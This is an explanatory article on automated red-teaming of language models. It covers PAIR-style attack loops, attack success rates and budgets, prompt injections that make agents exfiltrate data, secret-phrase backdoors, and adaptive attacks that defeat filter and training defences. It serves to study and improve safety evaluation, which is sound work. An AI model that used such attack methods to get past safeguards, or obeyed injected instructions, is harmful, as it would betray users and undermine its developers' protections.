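# Automated language-model attackers as a measure of how well a target model resists attack

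## How one language model is used to test another

Automated red-teaming tests a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having a second language model attack it. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as a request for help building a bomb. Many also add further protection, such as a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that blocks suspicious messages. Both kinds of protection are called safeguards. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a cipher is secure under stated conditions, but no such proof exists for widely used machine-learning algorithms, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) points out in its guide to attacks on AI systems. Developers therefore have to test their safeguards by attacking them. They give an attacker a limited number of tries and report how often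 the attack works as a percentage.

VentureBeat highlighted a result from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model. When the model worked in a coding environment, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts. With Anthropic's extra safeguards on, the rate fell to 2.09%. Interpreting these rates requires some knowledge of what the test involves.

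### The parts of a test

The test has five parts. The target is the model under test plus any safeguards the developer has switched on around it, so the same model with and without a blocking classifier counts as two targets. The attacker is a language model (the attacking model) plus everything the testers give it: instructions, tools, a memory of earlier tries, and some form of access to the target. It stands in for the adversary, meaning a real person or group who might attack the system once it is in use. The goal is the specific forbidden output or action that the attacker tries to obtain. The judge, which can be a person, a simple program or another language model, decides whether the attacker obtained it. All three kinds of judge make mistakes. The budget limits the number of messages or tries, the money, or the hours that the attacker may use.

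*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a test of this kind. In the most advanced part of the test, the developers' security team used DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, as the attacking model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS as the judge. They tested two targets and allowed 20 turns of conversation. The attacking model wrote each new turn, and the judge decided whether the attack had met its objective. Comparing another test with this one would require all of these details, including the turn limit.

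### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Testers look for two kinds of failure, jailbreaks and prompt injections, and people often mix up the names, as Willison (2024) complained. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate them by whose wishes the attack goes against. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer and gets the model to give help its safeguards should prevent, perhaps by wrapping the request in fiction. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by hiding an instruction in material the model will read while doing the user's job, and the model follows it.

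OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives an example of an injection in which a third party plants an instruction in an email, a web page or a code repository, and the model follows it and uploads sensitive data to an outside server. NIST explains that this is possible because these models take in data and instructions through the same channel. The user, who has done nothing wrong, is often the one harmed.

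In a jailbreak test, the attacker usually tries to get the target to write a piece of text, such as a phishing email, whereas in an injection test the goal is usually an action, such as deleting a file or sending an email that the user never authorized.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers also differ in their access to the target. A black-box attacker can only send messages and see the replies, like an ordinary customer. A white-box attacker can also see the model's architecture, its parameters (the numbers that training has set) and the calculations that lead to each reply. It can use these to work out mathematically which small change to a message would make a forbidden answer more likely, while a black-box attacker has to use trial and error. Nasr and colleagues also distinguish a middle case, in which the attacker sees replies along with the probabilities that the model assigned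 to possible outputs.

NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that normal users have. Testers run white-box attacks to learn how a system fares in the worst case. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so every adversary has white-box access to it.

### The attack loop

The usual black-box test is a loop, and PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is still a good way to learn it. Chao, Robey and colleagues designed PAIR to find jailbreaks without human involvement, and described it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). The models in their experiments are long out of date, but researchers still use PAIR as a baseline for newer attacks.

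The testers give the attacking model a brief that states the goal and asks for a message likely to make the target comply. The attacking model writes a message, and the target replies. The judge looks at both and returns a score of 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for anything else. After a 0, the attacking model receives the message, the reply and the score, then writes a revised message and a short assessment of whether it has improved on the last one. The loop continues until the judge returns a 1 or the attacking model reaches its cap on attempts.

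The attacking model keeps the whole conversation history and can build on it, but the target receives each candidate prompt in a new conversation, so it cannot detect repeated attempts.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these loops in parallel for each goal and stopped each one after three rounds, so the attacker could send at most 90 queries (single messages to the target) per goal. They used many short loops because most successes came on the first or second query of a loop. Results got worse when loops ran past 50 rounds, because the attacking model tended to get stuck repeating itself.

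In PAIR, every query is a complete attempt, meaning one full try at the goal that the judge scores as a success or a failure. In the 20-turn test in *LLMON*, an attempt is instead a whole conversation and can use many queries.

Today's attackers are much stronger than PAIR, but the loop has changed little. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained specifically to carry out attacks, also sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again.

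### From human red teams to automated ones

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to the 1960s, when the US military ran simulations to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. AI developers later adopted the practice and at first had people carry it out.

Testing with human attackers took a lot of labor. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk with its models and try to make them behave badly. The workers produced 38,961 attacks and rated their own success on a scale from 0 to 4. Most of them earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or roughly $1.50 to $1.90 per attack, whether or not it worked. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks.

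Some months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had used a language model to write test cases. They argued that human testers are expensive, which limits both the number and the variety of test cases a developer can collect. Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, wrote 500,000 questions. The researchers put each one to a chatbot built on the same model and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. The chatbot gave an offensive reply to 18,444 of the questions (3.7%).

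This simplest version had no loop, because Gopher wrote its questions without seeing any of the answers. Perez and colleagues then tried versions that learned from earlier successes. One of these, which they trained by rewarding it for drawing offensive replies, got them more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because training had narrowed it to one line of questioning that worked. The rate of offensive replies had risen more than tenfold even though the chatbot was the same. This result illustrates why Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to human testing.

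Automation still had advantages in speed and cost. Against Vicuna, a small open model that was easy to break, PAIR needed on average 34 seconds and less than three cents to find a jailbreak. (The targets and goals were different from those in Anthropic's exercise, so this is only roughly comparable with the $1.50.) One of OpenAI's main reasons for moving to automation was that human exercises take a long time to design and run. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic's automated system Anvil had cut some searches for weaknesses from weeks to hours.

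Automated attacks are also easier to repeat than human ones. A developer can use the same attacker, with the same goals and the same cap, on last year's model and this year's, whereas a human team would have learned new tricks in between. Chao and colleagues chose a freely available judge partly so that others could rerun their experiments. But their attacking model picked its words with some randomness, so a second run repeats the procedure and not the exact messages.

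Human red-teaming has continued alongside automated attacks. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its public contest to break AI agents in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes.

### From a run to a percentage

The usual summary of an automated test is the attack success rate, or ASR. It is the share of goals on which the attacker succeeds at least once within the budget:

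ASR at budget B = (goals reached within B) ÷ (goals tried)

Suppose a developer writes 50 goals and allows the attacker 20 attempts at each. The attacker reaches 6 of the goals and fails all 20 attempts at each of the other 44. The attack success rate (ASR) is 6 ÷ 50, or 12%, at 20 attempts.

The success rate is calculated per goal, not per attempt, which makes a large difference. Suppose the six successes came on attempts 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 19, and the attacker moved on to the next goal after each success. It then made 44 attempts on the goals it achieved and 880 on the goals it did not, so only about 0.65% of its 924 attempts worked. A headline could use either this figure or the per-goal rate to describe the same test.

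The same log also gives the ASR for any smaller cap. The attacker reached only one goal on the first attempt, so the ASR at 1 attempt is 2%. It had reached three by the fifth, so the ASR at 5 attempts is 6%. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports its results this way and calls the measure Success@K, where K is the number of attempts allowed. Some testers reverse the scale. *LLMON* reports "robustness", which is 1 minus the ASR, so our imaginary developer's ASR of 12% would appear there as 88%. Chao and colleagues report 88% for PAIR against Vicuna, but their figure is an ASR, meaning that the attacker reached 88 goals out of 100.

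The 12% partly reflects the target, but it also depends on the attacking model. With the same attacking model, goals and cap, PAIR's success rate was 88% on Vicuna, 48% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude 2. When Chao and colleagues kept Vicuna as the target and swapped the attacking model, the rate fell from 88% to 78% with one replacement and to 69% with another. The cap also affects comparisons between attackers. *Fair ASR* (2026) ranked eight attack methods by their average success on five targets. PAIR came eighth when each method could call the target once, third at five calls and sixth at a hundred.

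An attack's success rate depends on the environment in which the target model runs, so it doesn't measure the model's resistance alone. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's prompt-injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

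## What a successful attack shows and what a failed one shows

An attack success rate measures how often one attacker succeeded against one target. People who quote it usually want to know how well the target would resist the next attacker, whose success rate could be much higher or lower.

### Vulnerability as a maximum

Let s(a, T, g, b) be the probability that attacker a reaches goal g against target T within budget b. It is a probability because the same attacker can fail at a goal in one run and reach it in another. The attack success rate (ASR) estimates the average of s over the goals in the test.

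An adversary doesn't have to use the testers' attacker and would rather have a better one. The target's vulnerability is therefore the highest probability of success that any attacker within the adversary's reach could achieve:

V(T, g, b) = the largest s(a, T, g, b) over all attackers a that the adversary could field

Vulnerability in this sense depends on the adversary. An intelligence agency can field stronger attackers than a teenager can, so the same target is more vulnerable to the agency. Vulnerability can also rise without any change to the target, when someone publishes a better attack.

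Cryptographers have long used definitions of this kind. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000) define the "advantage function" of an encryption scheme as the most that any adversary with stated resources can gain over guessing. They count computing time separately from the number of encrypted messages the adversary sees, since the messages are usually harder to get. For three common ways of encrypting a long message, they prove an upper limit on this advantage, assuming the underlying cipher is sound, and describe attacks that come within a constant factor of that limit. Testers of language models can run attacks, but they have no proof that limits how well other attacks could do.

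Testers who only run attacks can establish only a lower bound on vulnerability. Their attacker is one the adversary could use, so its s can't exceed the highest s among the adversary's possible attackers. If it reaches 12% of the goals, the target's average vulnerability on those goals is at least about 12%, but it could be 13% or 100%. If a developer reports the same result as "88% robust", that figure is an upper bound on the target's robustness.

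Even two weak attackers can show how loose the bound is. Suppose one always reaches goals 1 to 6 out of 50 and no others, while a second always reaches goals 7 to 15 and no others. Their success rates are 12% and 18%, but an adversary who knows which one to use for each goal succeeds on 30% of the goals.

The bound has exceptions. A measured rate can exceed the true vulnerability if the attacker succeeded by chance on a small set of goals or the judge counted harmless replies as successes. It can also overstate how often a particular adversary would succeed if the testers gave their attacker access that the adversary would lack, such as access to the model's parameters.

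A bigger test reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of the choice of attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares attack tests to medical trials. If 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one, those figures describe the patients in the trial. To call the new drug better, a doctor has to infer how other patients would fare and decide that survival was the right thing to compare. The paper says testers should state in advance what counts as success, which population of goals they care about, and what resources and information the attacker has. The ASR is then an estimate of a well-defined probability. Testing more goals brings the estimate closer to that probability, but if the attacker was weak, the probability itself greatly understates the target's vulnerability.

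In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) defined the true risk of an image classifier, a program that names the object in a picture, as its worst performance over all permitted changes to an image. Researchers report its performance under one particular attack, so the measured risk can equal the true risk but never exceed it. Uesato and his colleagues called the difference "obscurity". A model can do well in a test because few harmful changes exist, or because the attack is bad at finding them.

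Stronger attacks reduced one published defence's accuracy from 75% under the original test to 0%. Another defence, whose developers had trained the model on attacks as they generated them, stayed at about 47%. The published scores alone would have ranked the weaker defence higher.

### Why success and failure are not symmetrical

One genuine success proves that a weakness exists. For that attacker, goal and budget, s is above zero, so V is too. Later failures don't change this unless the developer has changed the target. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism, because a tester who only wants to find examples of bad behavior doesn't need a valid success rate.

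The judge can mark an attack as successful even when the target produced nothing harmful. A single genuine success is also little evidence of how often the attack works. One success in two attempts and one in a thousand both show that the attack can work, but a developer deciding what to fix first would treat them very differently.

A failed attack proves only that this attacker failed at this budget. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that this asymmetry applies throughout computer security. People can observe that a system is insecure by watching someone break in, but they can't observe that it is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet. Herley mentions having used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which could mean that the password was safe or that it was weak and nobody tried to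 guess it.

The same argument applies to pessimistic claims. No series of failed attacks could refute "Somebody will break this model eventually", because it has no deadline. A claim that includes a budget is easier to test. Testers can check "This attacker reaches fewer than 5% of these goals in 100 attempts" in either direction, up to sampling error. "No attacker reaches 5% of these goals in 100 attempts" is a claim about vulnerability, which testers can refute by finding one attacker that does but can't confirm by testing.

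### From "the attacker failed" to "the target is robust"

People make this inference all the time, often without noticing that it needs several premises:

1. The attacker really did fail, and the judge didn't overlook a success.
2. The failure wasn't luck. (An attacker with a small chance of success can easily score zero in a short test, though statistics puts a limit on how large that chance could have been.)
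3. The test used the goals that the adversary will have and the version of the target that the adversary will meet.
4. The adversary will spend no more than the test's budget.
5. No other attacker that the adversary could field would do much better on the same budget.

Testers can address most of these premises by rereading the transcripts, running more attempts, testing the system that customers use, and estimating what an adversary could afford. The premise that usually fails is that no other attacker would do much better. The test log contains no evidence about this premise because it covers only the attacker the testers ran.

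Some extreme cases help to show what the inference depends on.

A target could refuse every harmful request unless the message contains a secret phrase of eight words, drawn at random from a list of 2,048. There are about 3 × 10²⁶ such phrases, so an attacker guessing a million of them has practically no chance. The ASR would be zero in every test, even though anyone who knows the phrase would succeed on the first query.

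*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a malicious trainer could use digital signatures, a standard cryptographic tool, to give a classifier a backdoor that works only with a secret key. Someone who can only query the classifier can't detect the backdoor. The paper also describes another construction in which the backdoor can't be detected even with a complete description of the model.

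Under the definition above, whether the target with the secret phrase is vulnerable depends on whether the adversary could have the phrase. For an outsider without it, V is close to zero and the test result was correct. For an insider, V is 1. If the phrase leaks, V becomes 1 for everyone, although the target hasn't changed.

If the attacking model has itself had safety training and refuses to write attacks, its success rate will be zero against every target, including one with no safeguards. Testers can easily detect this problem by running the same attacker on a target they know to be weak, as a control. PAIR's 0% success rate against Claude 2 is informative partly because the same attacker scored 88% against Vicuna. Without a result like the one against Vicuna, a reader can't tell whether the target resisted the attacks or the attacker refused to write them.

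Two targets can also have the same success rate and different weaknesses. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, alongside a version with extra safety training, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. They used 200 goals and three kinds of attack, with a cap of ten steps per goal, and found these success rates:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
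|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| GCG, which uses the target's parameters to search for a string of characters | 36% | 67% |

A tester who used only the templates would conclude that the safety training made almost no difference. A tester who used only PAIR would conclude that it helped a good deal, and one who used only GCG would conclude that it made the model less resistant. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training material, which consisted of attacks in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything a person would write.

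The best attack on SafeRL reached 83% of the goals, and the best attack on the other model reached 98%. Both figures are lower bounds, so they don't show which model is more vulnerable. A fourth attack could reach 99% of the goals on SafeRL. None of the three attacks adapted its strategy to the target's defences, and the researchers expect that attacks which did so would give tighter bounds.

### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

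The best evidence on how often the inference fails comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al.), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had been published with attack success rates near zero.

Some of the original tests used a static attack set, a fixed list of prewritten attacks that testers replay unchanged. Others ran a general-purpose attack program on a modest budget without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and his colleagues used adaptive attackers, which choose their next move based on the target's replies or what they know about the defence. The team had four methods: mathematical search using the model's internals, a language model trained by rewarding successful attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed variations, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence they picked the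 method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the scoring.

The automated attacks produced these results:

| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
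| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| | Data Sentinel | above 80% accuracy on the attacker's substitute task |

For comparison, static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The defences were the same in both tests, but changing the attacker raised the lower bound on their vulnerability from almost zero to almost 100%.

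MELON is a defense that uses a second, hidden run of the model to expose injected instructions. An automated search got past it 76% of the time without any information about this check. When the researchers gave the attacker the details of the design, the rate rose to 95%. The first result was therefore only a lower bound on MELON's vulnerability, though a tester who stopped there might have called the defense a partial success.

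According to Nasr and colleagues, static tests are misleading because developers often use known attacks while building a defence, for instance as training data. A test that replays similar attacks therefore mostly measures whether the defence has learned those examples. In their experience, defences with reported attack success rates near zero on public test sets are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

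The researchers assumed an adversary with a great deal of computing power and said they were not trying to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that failed in their tests may therefore still stop attackers with less time and money. When they attacked the filters, they also let the attacker see each filter's confidence score, which an ordinary customer might not get. They concede that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. They kept each defence's own test where they could, so the percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences.

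Even so, the original claims do not hold, since most were about robustness in general. The problem also extends beyond academic defences. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that pre-release red-teaming regularly misses failures, and mentions a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

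### Why language models make this harder

Image classifiers had the same problem, as the failure of the defences in 2018 showed, but researchers at least agreed on what they were trying to measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers lack even that agreement for language models.

In the standard image problem, the attacker may change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, such as 8 steps on a scale of 255. The attack succeeds if the classifier then names the wrong object. The set of allowed attacks and the meaning of success are both exact, so V is a well-defined maximum. Researchers can search that set efficiently using the model's gradients, and for some defences they can prove that no allowed change will work. Such a proof gives an upper bound on V, in addition to the lower bound from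 the search.

Almost any text is allowed as an attack on a language model, and there is no obvious rule for which attacks should count. Someone who asks a model to repeat a harmful paragraph, and supplies the paragraph, has technically obtained harmful output but has found no interesting weakness. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so the judge decides what counts as success. Text is also made of separate words, which can't be adjusted smoothly like the pixel values of an image, so mathematical search is much less efficient. When Rando and colleagues wrote, human experts were still finding attacks that automated methods missed. Companies also often update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test may be testing a different model.

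For V as defined, this means that testers are unsure what counts as success, can't list the attackers over which to take the maximum, and don't have a search method that reliably gets near that maximum. A low ASR is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than the same ASR would be for an image classifier.

Some researchers think language models are in one respect easier to defend than image classifiers. A classifier has to keep recognizing cats while resisting pictures that only look like cats to a machine, whereas a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that people can get the same knowledge in many ways, including by splitting a dangerous question into several harmless ones. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack than older ones on average, but they see little improvement against the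 worst attack, which defines V.

### How much a failure should count

A failed attack never proves that a model is robust, but it can still be strong evidence. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", but they still want developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences. A failed attack by a skilled, well-funded team should raise confidence in the target, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate by how much.

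Call a target robust if no attacker that the adversary could field can reach the goal within the budget, and weak otherwise. Every attacker fails against a robust target, so the probability of failure in that case is 1. The rule then simplifies to:

P(robust, given failure) = P(robust) ÷ [P(robust) + P(weak) × P(failure, given weak)]

The most important of these quantities is the probability that the attacker would have failed even if the target were weak. Uesato and colleagues recommend asking much the same question about any test, namely whether the attack would have found a weakness if there had been one.

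Take a reader who starts out thinking that the target has a 30% chance of being robust. The following figures are invented:

| Attacker that failed | Share of weak targets it misses | Chance that the target is robust, after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to attack | 100% | 30% |
| Replays a list of old attacks | 80% | 35% |
| Strong, adaptive and well funded | 10% | 81% |

A failed attack shows nothing about the target if the attacker model refused to attempt it, and very little if the attack came from an old list. If a strong attacker tried and failed, the target is probably robust against that attacker at that budget.

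The conclusion also depends on how likely the defence seemed to be robust before the attack. Someone who has just read about the 12 defences might give a new one only a 5% chance of being robust. The strong attacker's failure raises that almost sevenfold, to 34%, but the defence is still more likely to be weak than robust.

After the strong attacker fails, a second attacker's failure adds less evidence if the two use similar methods, because they will tend to miss the same weaknesses. If the second attacker would catch 90% of the weak targets that the first one missed, its failure raises the probability that the target is not weak from 81% to 98%. If it would catch only 20% of them, the probability rises to just 84%. Testers who use two attackers should therefore choose two that work differently.

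Real miss rates are hard to measure because nobody has a full list of a target's weaknesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* allows a rough estimate. On a selected group of scenarios where the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, so it missed 31% of the weaknesses that people had shown to exist. For the reader who started at 30%, a failure by an attacker with that miss rate would raise the chance that the target is robust to 58%. The estimate comes from one attacker on a small selection of defences and leaves out any weakness that the people also missed, so the true miss rate could be higher.

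The later paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that an automated attack beat an Anthropic classifier system that had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human testing with only one full success. The attack took months of research and development, and AISI points out that Anthropic had designed the system to resist less skilled people with smaller budgets. The human testing was decent evidence that the system could resist such people, but much weaker evidence that it could resist a government institute with months to spend on the problem.

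## What the attacker's budget is measured in

Testers can limit an attacker's messages, text, computation, money, time or accounts, and their choice can decide which of two attacks seems more efficient. Suppose attack X reaches a goal with 5 queries but uses 200,000 tokens on each, because the attacking model plans at length before writing. (Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write, usually short words or parts of longer ones.) Attack Y reaches the same goal with 500 queries at 1,000 tokens each, so it uses 100 times as many queries as X but half as many tokens.

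| Attack | Queries | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| Y | 500 | 500,000 |

Attacker X needs a hundredth as many queries as attacker Y, but Y uses half as many tokens. Only X succeeds under a cap of 100 queries, and only Y succeeds under a cap of 600,000 tokens. An adversary with a single account who expects a ban after a few dozen suspicious messages would choose X, while one with many accounts and little money would choose Y.

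*Fair ASR* reports a case of this. Two attacks each reached 60% of their goals against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. ReNeLLM, in which the attacking model may rewrite a request several times before sending it, needed a cap of one target query per goal but averaged 17.46 calls to the attacking model. PAIR needed a cap of 13 target queries per goal but averaged 7.14 calls to the attacking model.

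### What each unit limits

| Unit | What it counts | Whom it limits most |
|---|---|---|
| Target queries | Messages to the target | Outsiders whose usage the provider restricts |
| Attempts | Complete tries at a goal | Adversaries who get few chances at a victim |
| Tokens | Text that the models read and write | Customers who pay by the token |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations | Adversaries who run models on their own hardware |
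| Money | The whole bill | Criminals who need to make a profit |
| Hours | Working time or elapsed time | Small teams of skilled people |
| Accounts | Accounts lost to bans | Anyone who can't easily open new ones |

*Fair ASR* measures the attacker's budget mainly in target queries because every black-box attack has to query the target, providers restrict access with quotas and suspensions, and testers can count queries exactly even when the target is a closed model. But papers count queries differently. *Fair ASR* counts every reply the attacker gets from the target, including refusals and replies from practice runs. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) also counts calls to the attacking model, so its average of 35.3 queries per successful jailbreak for PAIR isn't comparable with a cap on target queries.

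For prompt injection, attempts are often a more natural unit than queries. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email gets one attempt each time an assistant reads it, no matter how many steps the assistant then takes.

Token counts depend on which models' tokens the testers include. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) adds up the input and output tokens of the attacking model, the target and the judge, including hidden reasoning tokens that appear only in the provider's usage statistics. This total is a fair measure of what the test used, but an adversary who reads the replies personally would not need the judge's tokens.

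A token cap also limits how much the attacking model can think, so raising the cap can turn a weak attacker into a strong one. The AI Security Institute reports that raising the caps on AI agents' computation changes their measured capability. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) describes the institute's advice to read any measured cyber risk together with the computation budget used in the test.

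#### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. They use a standard approximation for the cost of running a model once over a piece of text:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Running text through a model takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, and calculating gradients takes about twice as many. These two rules make it possible to compare very different attacks on one scale. In a single step of GCG, the attacker runs 128 variations of a string through the target, yet a ten-step cap counts this as one step. For a target with 7 billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens, that step takes about 180 trillion FLOPs. The same target needs about 3.5 trillion to write a 250-token reply.

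All three attacks reached every goal within ten steps against one model that had no safety training. Their success rates were the same, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as the ready-made templates to reach half of the goals.

FLOPs are less suitable for comparing targets of different sizes, because a larger target takes more computation to run whether or not it resists better. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models in the study, the computation GCG needed to reach half of the goals grew 20-fold. Model size grew about 15-fold, so much of the increase came from running a larger model. Some of it did reflect greater resistance, since GCG's final success rate fell from 99% to 73%. An adversary who uses a commercial model pays the provider's prices and doesn't see the FLOPs. *Fair ASR* also objects that outsiders usually can't calculate FLOPs for closed models.

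#### Money and hours

Money is easier to interpret, but the cost of an attack depends on what the attacker is trying to find and how efficiently it searches. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the goals in a field such as chemical weapons. The estimate multiplies the price of one attempt by the number of candidate jailbreaks an attacker would try before finding a good one, and by the number of attempts spent on each candidate. The result was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

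Those figures assume an attacker who tries each candidate on eight goals and drops it if it fails on more than half. For cyberattack goals against Gemini, this attacker would spend $581. An attacker who skipped this check and tested every candidate in full would spend about $6,200 for the same result.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they list the cost of finding one as more than $14,200. This figure is a statistical lower bound that reflects how far they searched. They give the same figure for Grok 4.5 and Gemini on biological weapons, where they also found none. The bound applies only to the kinds of attack they tried, none of which adapted to the target's replies.

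Hours are a common measure of a human attacker's effort. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which UKTN (2025) describes as a rise from minutes to several hours. Hours are less informative for an automated attacker, because running it on ten machines at once can shorten the attack without any change in how well the target resists.

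#### Accounts

Every query also gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, give this as their main reason for counting queries, but a query count goes up by one whether a message passes unnoticed or sets off an alarm.

Figures in *Fair ASR* show that two attacks can differ much more in how many of their queries are flagged than in how many they send. The paper's own attack, ReCode, sent 1,580 queries to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reached 46 of 100 goals. The service's content filter flagged 40.4% of those queries, or about 638. A version without one of ReCode's disguises sent 1,198 queries and reached 57 goals, and the filter flagged only about 181 of its queries. If a provider closed an account after every ten flagged queries, the attacker would lose about 64 accounts with the first version and about 18 with the second.

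### Information as a separate allowance

An attacker uses up queries and dollars but not information, so information should be counted separately. It can still greatly change how much the attacker can do with a given budget. For example, a lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries.

A classifier's score can show the attacker that one blocked message came closer to getting through than the last. Token probabilities can show that the target has become more likely to comply even though it still refuses. If the attacker can read the target's reasoning, it may learn which part of a message looked suspicious. If it knows how the defence works, it can avoid trying things that can't work, as in the attack on MELON.

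Testers sometimes give the attacker information without counting it as part of the budget. In PAIR, for instance, the attacking model sees the judge's verdict after every try. But an adversary who wants instructions for something they don't understand may have no reliable way to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the attacker's allowance in an "interface profile", which lists what the attacker may send, what the provider does to a reply before releasing it (such as summarizing the reasoning), and what the attacker gets back (such as token probabilities). The paper is about distillation, which means copying a model by training another one on its outputs, but the same profile would work for jailbreak tests.

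Small changes to the profile can affect the result. Some services let a customer write the opening words of the model's reply. When Libon and colleagues let their attacker begin each reply with the word "First", the copied model's accuracy rose by about five percentage points at every query budget they tried. DeepSeek offers this feature, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so a result from one service may not hold on the other.

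### Building an attacker and running it

Attackers have a one-time building cost and a running cost for each goal. The building cost includes writing templates, training an attacking model and finding out what works. Spread over many goals, it can become very small:

average cost per goal = (building cost ÷ number of goals) + running cost per goal

Suppose one attacker costs $50,000 to build and $2 per goal to run, and another costs nothing to build and $20 per goal to run. Over ten goals, including the cost of building it, the first costs $5,002 per goal, while the second costs $20. The first becomes cheaper after about 2,800 goals, and over 100,000 goals it costs $2.50 per goal.

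A query cap doesn't account for the work of building the attacker, because the count usually starts when the finished attacker sends its first message about a goal. In *JailbreakSkill* (2026), the attacker may query the target ten times per goal, but it starts with 16 ready-made techniques to choose from. *Fair ASR* counts practice queries to the target but not the work of writing templates by hand. One such template, from an attack called CodeAttack, succeeded on 62% of the goals on Llama 3.1 8B with a single query each, more than PAIR did with ten. That single query doesn't include the work somebody had already done to write the template.

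An attacker can also prepare its attacks on a different model and query the target only when they are ready. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to prepare strings on a very small open model and then tried them on a larger one. The strings achieved 15% of the attack goals, and the success rate levelled off early in their preparation.

The $58 price for Grok 4.5 also leaves out the cost of building the researchers' toolkit of 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone who doesn't already have the toolkit, the prices are useful only for comparing models. The price doesn't account for the attacker's experience either. Random combinations of the techniques gave 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 in 1,000 tries, while combinations chosen by one experienced red-teamer gave 385 in 500.

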